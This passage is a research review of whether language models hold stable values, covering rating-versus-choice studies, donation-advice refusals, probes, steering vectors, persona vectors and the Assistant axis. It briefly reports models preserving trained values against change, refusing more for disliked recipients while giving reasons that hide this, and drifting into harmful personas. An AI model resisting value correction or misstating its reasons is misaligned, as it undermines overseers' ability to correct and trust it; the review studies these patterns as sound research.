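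Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for this calculation. All 17 averaged above 0.5 in each of the four collections. Ten, all chat models, also passed every check the researchers had set in advance, such as giving usable answers to at least 80% of the items in each collection. Base models often failed to answer in the required form, so we can't tell from this study whether their ratings would have predicted their choices.

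The researchers also compared the values the answers expressed. They used a model to score how far each text supports or opposes each of Schwartz's ten values, and ranked the values for each method. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers.

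Some of this difference could come from the scoring. The profiles for ratings and choices are based on the same ready-made responses, so a mislabelled response distorts both in the same way and raises their agreement. Comparisons with free answers don't get this boost. The scoring model also found no value in almost half of the free answers, and no configuration met the coverage rule in all four collections. When three people labelled 200 of the free answers, they agreed only moderately (0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This makes it hard to say how much the models' priorities changed when they wrote freely.

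Under Campbell and Fiske's second condition, if a model's ratings and free answer express the same view of a situation, they should resemble each other more than ratings and free answers from different situations do. They did in all 18 configurations where the researchers could make this comparison, but the median difference was only 0.07 on a similarity scale from -1 to 1. The human questionnaire matched the free answers even less well, with almost no correlation between their rankings of the ten values (0.037, across 14 configurations).

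The models agreed most consistently with their own earlier answers. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, -1 if it chose the ready-made one in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test had a median score of 0.79, and all of them favoured their own answers. If order never mattered, a score of 0.79 would mean that a model chose its own answer about nine times in ten.

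Models' preference for their own answers may have little to do with values. A model's own answer is in its own style and mentions whatever it treated as important, while the ready-made responses came from elsewhere. Models often preferred their own answers even when the scoring model found that those answers expressed different values from the models' ratings, which suggests that style or quality matters more. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the model rewrite each ready-made response in its own style before choosing.

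Option order also affected the choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned towards the first position and eight towards the second. Since every pair appeared in both orders, a model without this bias would pick option A half the time, but the rates ranged from about 39% to 66%. This bias does not explain the models' preference for their own answers, because only choices that stayed the same in both orders counted for or against that preference.

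### Questionnaire scores and practical advice

Chetvergov and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not say how well people's ratings, choices and free answers would agree. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten chat models with people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and they included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

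The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, divided equally between work, money, education, relationships and ethics. In one, a separated mother asks what to do about her former partner's plan to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every request, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions, and each model had to pick one of four options in each. They also gave the models a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Fifty-five Americans completed the questionnaire and about 110 of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the responses of the 47 who passed their attention checks.

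Questionnaire scores and choices agreed poorly, with a correlation across the ten values of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. When the researchers named a value and asked for the matching action, four of the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, so an inability to match actions to values doesn't explain the models' result.

Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, but the scenarios may explain much of it. A person who cares deeply about nature can have no use for that value when advising someone on how to pay off a credit card. The choices also depended heavily on the options. All ten models chose the values in nearly the same proportions, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models, and the human average correlated with the models' average at 0.99. The simplest explanation is that only some values lead to sensible advice on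 Reddit, in which case the choices are weak evidence of what any one model favours.

The results also fail Campbell and Fiske's test. The models' choices were almost identical, so GPT-4o's questionnaire answers would predict Claude's choices about as well as GPT-4o's own. The gap between stated values and choices therefore can't show that a particular model lacks the values it professes. People had a gap nearly as large, so if the gap shows that models in general lack values, it shows the same about people.

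The scenario results depended less on the wording of the prompt than the questionnaire results did. Huang and colleagues had five models rewrite each prompt, then divided the standard deviation across the five versions by the mean. This ratio was 9.3% for the questionnaire, or about 0.4 points on a score of 4 out of 6. It was 2.5% for the scenarios, or a quarter of a percentage point for a value that a model chose 10% of the time.

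Concrete choices may well be steadier than self-descriptions, but this is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Each value appeared as an option 6,000 times in the scenarios and in only a handful of questionnaire items, so a model could change hundreds of its choices in opposite directions without much effect on the totals. The new wordings also changed what the questionnaire asked. One version told the model to consider its own "personality" or "inclinations", while another asked about its reasoning patterns and the principles behind its responses. Some of the 9.3% may therefore reflect reasonable answers to different questions.

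### Short answers and long ones

Chatbot users often want several paragraphs rather than a letter or a number. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether short and long answers imply the same values. They used base and post-trained versions of five small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to honesty and courage, among other values, and silence to privacy and independence. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and estimated the strength of 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks players in team video games. If a model keeps choosing actions linked to honesty, honesty's estimated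 strength rises, whichever other values are linked to those actions.

For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, putting those based on its most important values first. GPT-4o then labelled the values in every argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the agreement only modestly. Even among the long answers, scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with scores from five. The models were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on survey topics such as crime and automation, which fits what Moore and colleagues found about contested subjects.

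The method itself adds a lot of noise. Many of the 301 labels overlap, such as respect for boundaries and respect for personal space, so GPT-4o could easily label the same idea differently in two answers. A small model may also ignore the instruction about order and start with its most persuasive argument, or the one that sets up the others. OLMo 7B ordered its values inconsistently even when given the same long prompt repeatedly, so its long answers couldn't have agreed well with any other set of answers. Röttger and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire answers with essays is easier to interpret because they looked for outright reversals of opinion.

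### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work to bring about outcomes they care about, as people often do. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, compare outcomes about religions, countries, animals and political policies, and fitted utility models of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

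The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model every task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts without being told about the promised outcomes.

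If a preferred prize motivated better work, the text written for it should have won most of the time. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges declared a tie on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so any real effect on quality was probably small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Texts written for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than texts written when the prompt offered no prize.

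The judges could detect better writing on these tasks. When the researchers added a plea for the model's best effort, the resulting text won 76.8% of comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. When the prize was harmful, such as research into biological weapons, the text won only 40.5% of comparisons with text written for no prize, even after the researchers removed refusals. The models therefore processed the prompt's description of the prize, and some prizes affected their work.

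### Donation advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found more of a connection between preferences and conduct in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. The models compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them directly. The ranking from the paired comparisons correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model.

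In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their own preferences, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among the 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. Nobody told the models to follow their preferences, but the question about pairs acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

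The agreement is impressive, but the methods are similar. Asking which of two recipients a model prefers and asking which one a user should support both force a choice between the same pair. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, dividing the $100,000 provides better evidence because it uses a different format.

Refusals are a more distinct kind of behaviour. The models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts before the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they had ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Post-training might explain both patterns, if it taught the models to be wary of controversial organisations and so to rank those organisations low and avoid discussing them. But a trained wariness that affects rankings, advice and refusals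 would itself be a disposition that shows across situations.

The models' stated reasons did little to reveal this pattern. When three of the models refused to advise on recipients they liked, they nearly always called the choice a personal decision. With recipients they disliked, they gave that reason in only 51–61% of refusals and cited neutrality in more than a quarter. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model's preferences affected both how often it refused and the reason it gave.

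Preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. In one test, correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The largest reported gain was about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers also found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as web searches and hacking exercises, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

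Games are another way to compare stated preferences with choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers, then used them to predict the outcomes of the models' choices in the final round of several games, when players have no future rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model. Preferences about money may transfer poorly because money in a game is useless to a chatbot, though a trained habit of appearing unselfish could have the same effect.

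### Whether a value has to motivate effort

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate models the way equivalent preferences might motivate animals. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested. They also write that coherent choices are no evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other contexts, which is too strong given the results on donation advice and refusals. Their conclusion about desires also doesn't imply that no value underlies the rankings, because a value can guide choices without acting as a reward.

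Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may outweigh a model's other preferences when the task is to help a user. Similarly, a translator who would rather support famine relief than a donkey sanctuary may translate with the same care whichever charity her client promises to give her fee to. Her preference still determines where she donates, but she works equally hard in either case because she thinks every job deserves proper work.

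The models had room to improve on the four kinds of writing, so a simple limit on their ability can't explain why the prizes had no effect. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, reports that a plea for maximum effort didn't raise scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models may already have been working at full effort. The researchers had to look for tasks on which the plea did help, and chose the four kinds of writing for that reason.

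But it is unclear whether the plea made the models try harder or changed their idea of what the user wanted. Texts written after the plea were longer and used rarer words, and the reports on technical failures grew by an average of 66 words. The judges tended to favour such texts. A model that read the plea as a request for longer, more elaborate writing would produce them without trying harder. A promise to fund famine relief contains no such request. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic of the essay or report, which could have discouraged them from responding to the prize.

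One reader of the post suggested that the models may not have believed the prizes were real. The researchers reply that harmful prizes did affect the writing and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. The written reasoning is the stronger evidence, because a model trained to avoid anything connected with biological weapons might write worse even if it took the prize to be imaginary.

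These alternatives don't explain everything. Someone who cared about 1,000 lives and could save them by writing a better essay would notice this and try harder without being told to. The seven models didn't, and letting them reason first didn't help on the essay task, the only one where the researchers tried it. On a dispositional theory, caring about lives includes being ready to act when there is a chance to save them. These models seem to lack that readiness, at least when the action is to write well. They may still have another part of caring, a tendency to favour saving more lives when asked to choose.

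Preferences may work more as limits than as goals. Harmful prizes lowered the quality of the writing, and Slama and colleagues' models refused more often when they disliked a recipient. Zhou and Ackerman also saw a hint of this in their main experiment, where the preferred prize won 57.3% of comparisons in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gap. The effect came entirely from political policies and seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for favoured ones. They noticed this pattern afterwards in a small part of the data, so it needs a separate test.

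Refusals are harder to dismiss as stated preferences than donation advice is. Someone who holds the no-values view could accept these results and say that donation advice is only the preference question in another form, but the researchers counted refusals without asking the model to express a preference. Other experiments have found that some models act to preserve their trained values under pressure to change them, which is even harder to describe as a survey answer.

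## Whether something inside the model stays fixed when answers change

Ratings, choices and refusals are all outputs, so a change of framing could alter any of them even if the model had a settled preference. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look for the preference in the internal activity that precedes the output.

### Reading a property and changing it

For every token, after each layer, the network holds a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state. It computes the next token from the hidden state of the last one. A linear probe gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the results:

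reading = w · x + b

Here x is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b so that the reading matches something they already know about each example, such as how highly the model ranks a task. The weights define a direction, and the reading rises as the hidden state moves along it. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so researchers test it on examples it wasn't trained on.

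To steer a model, researchers add a direction to the hidden state while the network runs:

new state = old state + α × v

The direction v can come from a probe or from a difference in means, which is the average state over texts that show some property minus the average over texts that don't. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), the log-odds of the favoured answer change almost in proportion to α until the push becomes too strong. A sensible control is a random direction of the same length, which shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

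A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose a model prefers solving equations to writing insults. A probe that only detects mathematical notation would predict its choices between such tasks very well without detecting any preference. Steering the model along the probe's direction helps check whether the network uses the property, and it often succeeds. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along its probes and had another model judge the replies. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the judge identified the intended shift more reliably as the steering got stronger.

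But the network may still use a property even if steering along the probe's direction fails. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared many directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was different from the best direction for steering it.

### A test for a fixed preference

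These tools allow a more direct test of whether a preference persists across framings. A researcher finds a direction that tracks a value and checks whether its reading stays the same when a new framing flips the answer. She then steers the model along that direction and checks whether the answers shift the same way under every framing.

In the earlier log-odds example, the model leaned towards "yes" by 0.5, and the order of the options added or subtracted 1, so it said "yes" 82% of the time in one order and 38% in the other. A direction that represented the leaning would have a value of 0.5 in both orders, while one that represented only the final answer would have a value of 1.5 in one order and -0.5 in the other. If steering raised the leaning by 1, the model would say "yes" 92% and 62% of the time, making "yes" the more likely answer in both orders.

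Both steps are necessary. A probe that merely recognises questions about euthanasia would also give a constant reading, because the topic is the same under every framing. Steering alone can also mislead, because it can make a model choose something it had no leaning towards. Testing the steered model on negated statements would show whether steering changes its approval of euthanasia or only makes it say "yes" more often.

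The elicitation view predicts the constant reading and the uniform shift. On the no-values view, a direction that predicts answers in one format should mostly fail to predict them in others, or its reading should flip along with the answer. On the characters view, the reading should change only when the speaker does, so it should stay the same when the options are relabeled and change when the model is prompted to play a villain. The measurement view predicts less, because it leaves open whether there is a value to find. If there is one and the questionnaire measures it poorly, the reading should predict the model's behavior better than its questionnaire score does.

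### Before and after the answer

Chetvergov and colleagues recorded hidden states while their models rated responses, chose between them and wrote their own. They stored the state at the last token of the prompt and at the first and last tokens of the answer, along with the average over the answer. They compressed each state to 256 numbers, trained probes on 3,111 situations, used 992 others to pick the best layer, and tested on the remaining 1,041. The table gives median test scores for the chat models.

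| What the probe predicts | End of the prompt | Average over the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response (rank correlation) | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| Choice between two ready-made responses (accuracy, 0.5 by chance) | 0.725 | 0.772 |
| Values expressed in the free answer (rank correlation) | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Choice between the model's own answer and a ready-made one (accuracy, 0.5 by chance) | 0.500 | 0.635 |

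The scores are higher once the model has started to answer. Hidden states recorded during the answer contain information about its words, as Chetvergov and colleagues point out, so a probe should predict the decision more accurately from them whether the model forms its preference before or while answering. For ratings, the best layer at that stage was typically the first, where the state mostly reflects the words themselves.

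Only the readings from the end of the prompt bear on whether a preference existed beforehand, and they are hard to interpret too. The probe predicted ratings well at that point, but it may have recognised kind or sensible responses, which most chat models rate highly. For choices that involved the model's own answer, the probe did no better than chance, even though the prompt had already determined the choice because the model ran at temperature zero. The information may have been in a form that a linear probe can't read, in the states of earlier tokens, or lost in the compression to 256 numbers.

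The probes for choices also failed to transfer between the four collections of situations. At the end of the prompt, probes for ratings scored 0.665 above a shuffled-label baseline when tested on other collections, while probes for choices scored 0.079 below it. So the experiment found no direction for choices that was shared across collections, even though the models' ratings predicted their choices in every collection. Chetvergov and colleagues note that behaviour can be consistent even when a probe trained on one collection transfers poorly to another. They did not steer the models, and they claim only that the answers can be decoded from the models' internal states, not that those states caused the answers.

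Probes could also add to the earlier test of whether reasoning reveals a preference or constructs one. If the preference exists before the reasoning starts, a probe's reading at the end of the prompt should predict the conclusion that most runs reach. Otherwise it should predict little.

### Directions for characters

A direction that tracks a value may not be specific to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues review evidence that post-trained networks reuse representations of characters learned from ordinary text. Some of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of a very large set. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the chatbot built from it, so post-training seems to leave most of the features in place. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active in text where people show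 those traits. When researchers added the same features to a chatbot's activity, the Assistant showed the corresponding traits.

This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training mainly selects among characters the network can already simulate. It also makes the Assistant's values harder to identify. If the network uses one feature for honesty in every character, a high reading may mean either that the Assistant is being honest or that it is writing about someone who is.

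Researchers can also obtain such directions on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how Chen and colleagues build persona vectors from a plain description of a trait such as "evil". An automatic procedure collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between their average hidden states. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait in a model's replies, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

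Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 responses per role. The main dimension on which the roles differed had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. This dimension was almost the same in all three models, and the Assistant was close to the consultant end. The researchers then defined the Assistant axis as the model's average state when it answers as itself minus its average state across the roles.

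The axis seems to exist before models are trained to act as the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often described a religious purpose.

### Drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions on the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations of each kind. The models stayed in the Assistant's usual range when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of a user's message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply's.

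Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful character produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time, and pushing the models towards the Assistant reduced that rate. In a gentler version, the researchers intervened only when a model's reading on the axis fell below a threshold, and raised it to that threshold. On Qwen and Llama, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful replies without lowering scores on tests of ability.

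The axis could make the characters view easier to test, because it can identify the Assistant regardless of whether its answer is awkward for that view. If relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" flips a moral judgment but the position on the axis stays the same, a change of character is a poor explanation. It is a good explanation if a request for a Reddit post moves both the position and the answer, and holding the position fixed restores the old answer.

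However, the axis shows only how far a character is from the Assistant. Angels and demons are about equally far from it, but demons gave harmful replies more often. Two characters with opposite views on euthanasia could therefore have the same position on the axis. Lu and colleagues measured harmful replies and claims about identity, not answers to the same value question in several formats, so we don't yet know how much framing instability comes with drift along the axis.

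### One direction, several sets of preferences

The study closest to the proposed test is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026). They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes. They then gave the model one task at a time and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

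The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate program that encodes only the content of a text did worse, so the subject of a task doesn't fully explain the result. This is already some evidence for the elicitation view, because the prompts used for the probe contained no choice, yet its predictions matched what the model tended to choose when it compared two tasks.

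In Gemma, the direction also controlled choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states of the first task's words and subtracted it from the second's. The chance that the model picked the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to about 99% at the strongest positive one. A random direction had no effect.

They then told the model to play other characters. For 500 harmful tasks, they wrote harmless versions on the same topics and read the hidden state after the model had apparently carried out each task. With the Assistant, the harmless versions scored higher by 4.52 on average. With an evil character, the harmful ones scored higher by 1.15. The probe that used only the text still scored the harmless versions higher.

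Steering with the Assistant's direction also worked on every character, raising the chance of picking the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% on average across six characters. The probe predicted the evil character's preferences less well, with a correlation of 0.24, which explains only about 6% of the variation. The Assistant's own utilities were worse predictors, since they correlated negatively with those preferences, at -0.15.

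So, at least in Gemma, characters partly share a direction but rank tasks differently along it, just as two restaurant critics can both use five stars and disagree about every restaurant. A shared direction is therefore no evidence of a shared value. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that persisted across the characters the model played. That fits the characters view better than the idea that one hidden agent with its own goals plays every character.

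However, steering had no comparable effect in Qwen. A probe trained on Qwen's default Assistant also predicted almost nothing about a version trained to be sadistic, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate. It is also unclear exactly what the direction represents. It separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as how well a text fits what the current character would say.

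The prompt changes in this study also differed from those that produce framing instability. An instruction to be evil, or a statement that the model adores cheese, gives the model a reason to choose differently. A reading that changes with such prompts shows that the direction responds to preferences, but not whether the reading would stay the same when an irrelevant format change flips the answer.

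### Steering cultural values between settings

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, came closer to asking whether one direction works across contexts. They used three small open models and 600 dilemmas about family, work or the law. Each dilemma had two options from opposite ends of one of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural dimensions, such as keeping religious holidays at a company or replacing them with elective ones. They recorded a model's hidden states for each situation followed by one option, then for the same situation followed by the other. For each dimension, they averaged the differences between the two to get a direction.

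Steering moved the models' answers in both directions, but it rarely moved them on the intended dimension alone. For every point they moved on that dimension, they moved 0.72 to 0.81 points on the other. Dang and colleagues point out that the two dimensions are also correlated across countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real association between them.

They also took the direction from one setting and applied it in another. Llama's answers shifted fairly evenly. Qwen's shifted in opposite ways in the workplace and legal dilemmas, and Gemma's shifted a lot on the dimension the researchers weren't targeting, especially in the legal dilemmas. If a direction represented a single value guiding all the answers, pushing along it should have had roughly the same effect in every setting, so the results for Qwen and Gemma are evidence against this. But family, work and law are different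 situations rather than different framings of one choice, and a person may reasonably be more traditional in one than in another.

The directions came from the wording of the options, not from what the models chose, so a model that leaned neither way would still have a direction for the difference between secular and traditional answers, and steering along it could change what the model picked. The word "probing" in the title is also misleading, because Dang and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", which framing disturbs, and did not train a probe on hidden states. *GYROval* nonetheless cites the study as showing that a value direction can be read from internal activity.

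### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measures one value direction when changing only the format flips the answer, and then steers along that direction in each format. The tools to do this exist, and Gemma-3-27B would be a reasonable model to start with because steering works on it.

The researcher should choose framings that change many answers, because otherwise there is little to explain. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the verdicts of four models usually stayed the same after superficial edits to a story. They changed more often when the story was told from a different point of view, and most often when the model had to answer in a different format. The answer format is therefore the best thing to vary. A probe trained on answers in a single format could learn that format's bias along with the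 preference, so the researcher should train it on several formats and test it on another. She should also probe the model's internal state before it starts to answer, since afterwards the probe may be detecting the answer itself.

She would also need to rule out simpler properties. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found parts in each of 14 models that change a moral answer when researchers copy the activity of those parts from one prompt into another. Such a part could respond to moral content, to any judgment about what one ought to do, including etiquette, or simply to the word "morally". *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) varies the style of moral reasoning and the verdict separately, so that a direction for thinking about consequences isn't mistaken for a direction for approval.

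Finding a direction whose reading stays fixed when the answers change would be more informative than finding one whose reading shifts. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that all tracked the same preferences, so if the reading along one changes with the format, the reading along another may not. A direction can also change meaning, and they cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which directions for properties such as factuality came to represent different things during a conversation, depending on the role the model was playing. But a researcher who tries enough directions will find one that looks constant by chance, so she has to choose it on one set of questions and test it on another.

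## What each view predicts and which tests would separate them

If an internal direction stayed fixed while the answers changed, that would be strong evidence against the no-values view, but it wouldn't show whether clumsy prompts or a bad questionnaire had caused the changes. No single test separates all four views. The table lists what each view predicts for seven tests.

| Test | No values | Characters | Elicitation | Measurement |
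|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format changes on value, factual and arbitrary questions | Value answers shift as much as arbitrary ones | Small shifts, unless the format suggests another speaker | Value answers shift less than arbitrary ones, mostly in close choices | Large shifts on questionnaire items of every kind |
| Whether answers to different questions shift together | No, apart from habits such as saying "yes" | Yes, in proportion to how much the characters disagree | No, the errors are unrelated | Yes, but by type of item rather than by content |
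| Prediction of held-out framings | Poor | Good once a few answers reveal the speaker | Good from one combined ranking | Poor from the old instrument, good from a better one |
| New instrument designed for models | Shifts remain | Shifts remain when the speaker changes | Single answers still shift, averages agree | Most shifts disappear |
| Conduct that has a cost | Stated values don't predict it | They predict it while the same character is active | The combined ranking predicts it | Only the new instrument predicts it |
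| Internal direction under changed framing | Flips with the answer | Changes only with the speaker | Stays fixed | No firm prediction |
| Training on a single value | Change stays close to the trained format | Change spreads to other traits of people who hold the value | The value appears in every format | The new instrument detects the change better |

The predictions in the measurement column assume that there is a value to find.

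Researchers have already proposed parts of this programme in three studies, none of which runs all seven tests. Chetvergov and colleagues ask when ratings, choices and generated text support the same claim about a model. *GYROval* gives every model the same scenarios in every role. Gilg and colleagues state what their probe should predict if characters share a preference direction, and what it should predict if they don't.

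### Control questions, costs and training

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of post-trained models on factual and value questions, varying the prompts for both in the same ways. For each question, they calculated the share of versions that received the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions. The averages hardly differed when near-synonyms replaced some of the words (0.938 and 0.933), and differed most when the options changed order (0.485 and 0.328).

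Much of the instability therefore isn't specific to values. The remaining gap between value and factual questions is weak evidence that values are absent, because models answer many factual questions with high confidence, and format changes flip confident answers less often. A fairer comparison would use factual questions that the model answers with as little confidence as the value questions. It would also include arbitrary questions, such as which of two identical envelopes to open, where there is no basis for preferring either option.

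A researcher can test whether a model will give up one thing it favours to get another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use scenarios in which two values support different actions and the model can take only one. In the largest test of training on a single value, they also trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values and measured how each copy's actions changed on 66 values.

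Let a be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's actions served a value before training, and let a′ be the same score after training. The effect is (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose and (a′ − a)/a if it fell. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because training closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1.

Training on a value consistently made the models act on it in these dilemmas, although much of the training data consisted of ranked replies to ordinary requests. This is evidence against the prediction that training changes only the trained format. The effects on other values were almost unrelated to the similarity of the values' written descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.05). The hidden states of a model applying each value predicted these effects better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. The characters view predicts some such pattern, because values that go together in people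 should move together. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained, and two values may share hidden states only because the same replies express both.

### No values or several characters

The no-values view and the characters view both allow large shifts. They differ in whether the answers to different questions vary together, which a researcher can test in four steps:

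1. She has the model play several distinct speakers, such as a bishop and a libertarian columnist, and records how far their answers differ on each question.
2. She drops these instructions and asks every question under every framing, many times, always in a new conversation.
3. She combines each question with its negation, which cancels any habit of saying "yes", and subtracts the question's average over all framings.
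4. She checks whether the remaining shifts follow the differences she recorded in step 1.

If the speakers' yes rates differ by 80, 40 and 0 percentage points on three questions, the mixture formula predicts shifts in the same proportion, such as 20, 10 and 0 points. On the no-values view, shifts of 5, −15 and 10 would be just as likely.

The new conversations matter because a model's first answer affects its next one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "yes" or "no" as a model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the change in its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In each of 22 open models, removing a single direction from the hidden states eliminated at least 83% of the effect. Two answers in one conversation can therefore match because of a general pull from the earlier answer, even if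 neither reflects a character. This makes answers from one conversation hard to interpret, but it doesn't refute the characters view, since an earlier answer is also evidence about who is speaking, as in the game of twenty questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. For a similar reason, *PICon* (2026), a test of simulated people, repeats questions after resetting the conversation.

Response habits can also make answers move together. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claims to have experiences and how socially desirable its answers are. A framing that made a model more reluctant to claim experiences could shift dozens of answers at once. A researcher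 who finds a strong common pattern therefore also has to check that it matches the differences between speakers that they recorded beforehand.

She can also check that her method detects characters in models that have been told to play them. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that when models play assigned characters, their opinions on unrelated issues are 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Raising the temperature weakened the correlations by making the answers more random. If her method misses a pattern this strong, it will also miss a weaker one in a chatbot that nobody has told to play a character.

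### Several characters or one badly expressed preference

If the shifts are patterned, the next step is to count the profiles behind them. A profile is a list of yes rates, one for each question. The elicitation view predicts that one profile is enough to explain the answers, with each framing disturbing them haphazardly. The characters view predicts several profiles, mixed in proportions that vary with the framing.

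The researcher can reuse the earlier test on held-out framings, in which each extra profile has to improve the predictions, but she has to start with a single profile. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) sorted models into profiles using a statistic that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, but it considered only two to six profiles, so it could not have found that one was enough.

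Predicting how a model will answer under a new framing is also harder than recognising the model from its answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) identified models from their answers in unseen runs and, less accurately, in another language. The signature used to identify each model included which questions it declined to answer, so a model can be recognisable by its habits alone.

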